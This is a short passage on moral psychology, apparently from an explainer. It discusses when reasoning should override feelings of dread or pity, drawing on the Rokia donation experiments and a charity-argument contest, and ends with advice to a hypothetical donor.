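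People may respond to a real risk before they can say what it is, as with unease about Julie and Mark, so being unable to defend a feeling isn't enough reason to dismiss it. The woman should look for facts that would show her dread is mistaken, such as her friend having asked for criticism this blunt. If an argument would calm her equally well whether the message was cruel or kind, she can't use it to tell which the message was.

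Correcting a feeling can also make people care less without making them help anyone else more. In the experiments with Rokia, the girl in Mali, warning people about the bias reduced gifts to her without increasing gifts to anyone else. The main effect in those experiments has failed to replicate, but Tagesson and colleagues also found it easier to lower people's empathy than to raise it. The instructions that McAuliffe and colleagues compared showed the same pattern. Persson and Savulescu worry that people who tried to do without empathy might stop caring about anyone's welfare, including their own future welfare.

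Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Nautilus describes a contest for arguments that would persuade people to give to charity. Average donations ranged from $3.32 to $3.98 among people who read one of the five finalists, compared with $2.58 in a control group, although earlier arguments had made no difference. The winning entry, by Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer, included emotional content, describing an infection that gets into children's eyes and can blind them.

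If the donor first reasons herself out of her pity for Leila, she may keep the $2,000. She can reduce that risk by deciding, while she is still upset, to give the money away, and only then working out who should get it.
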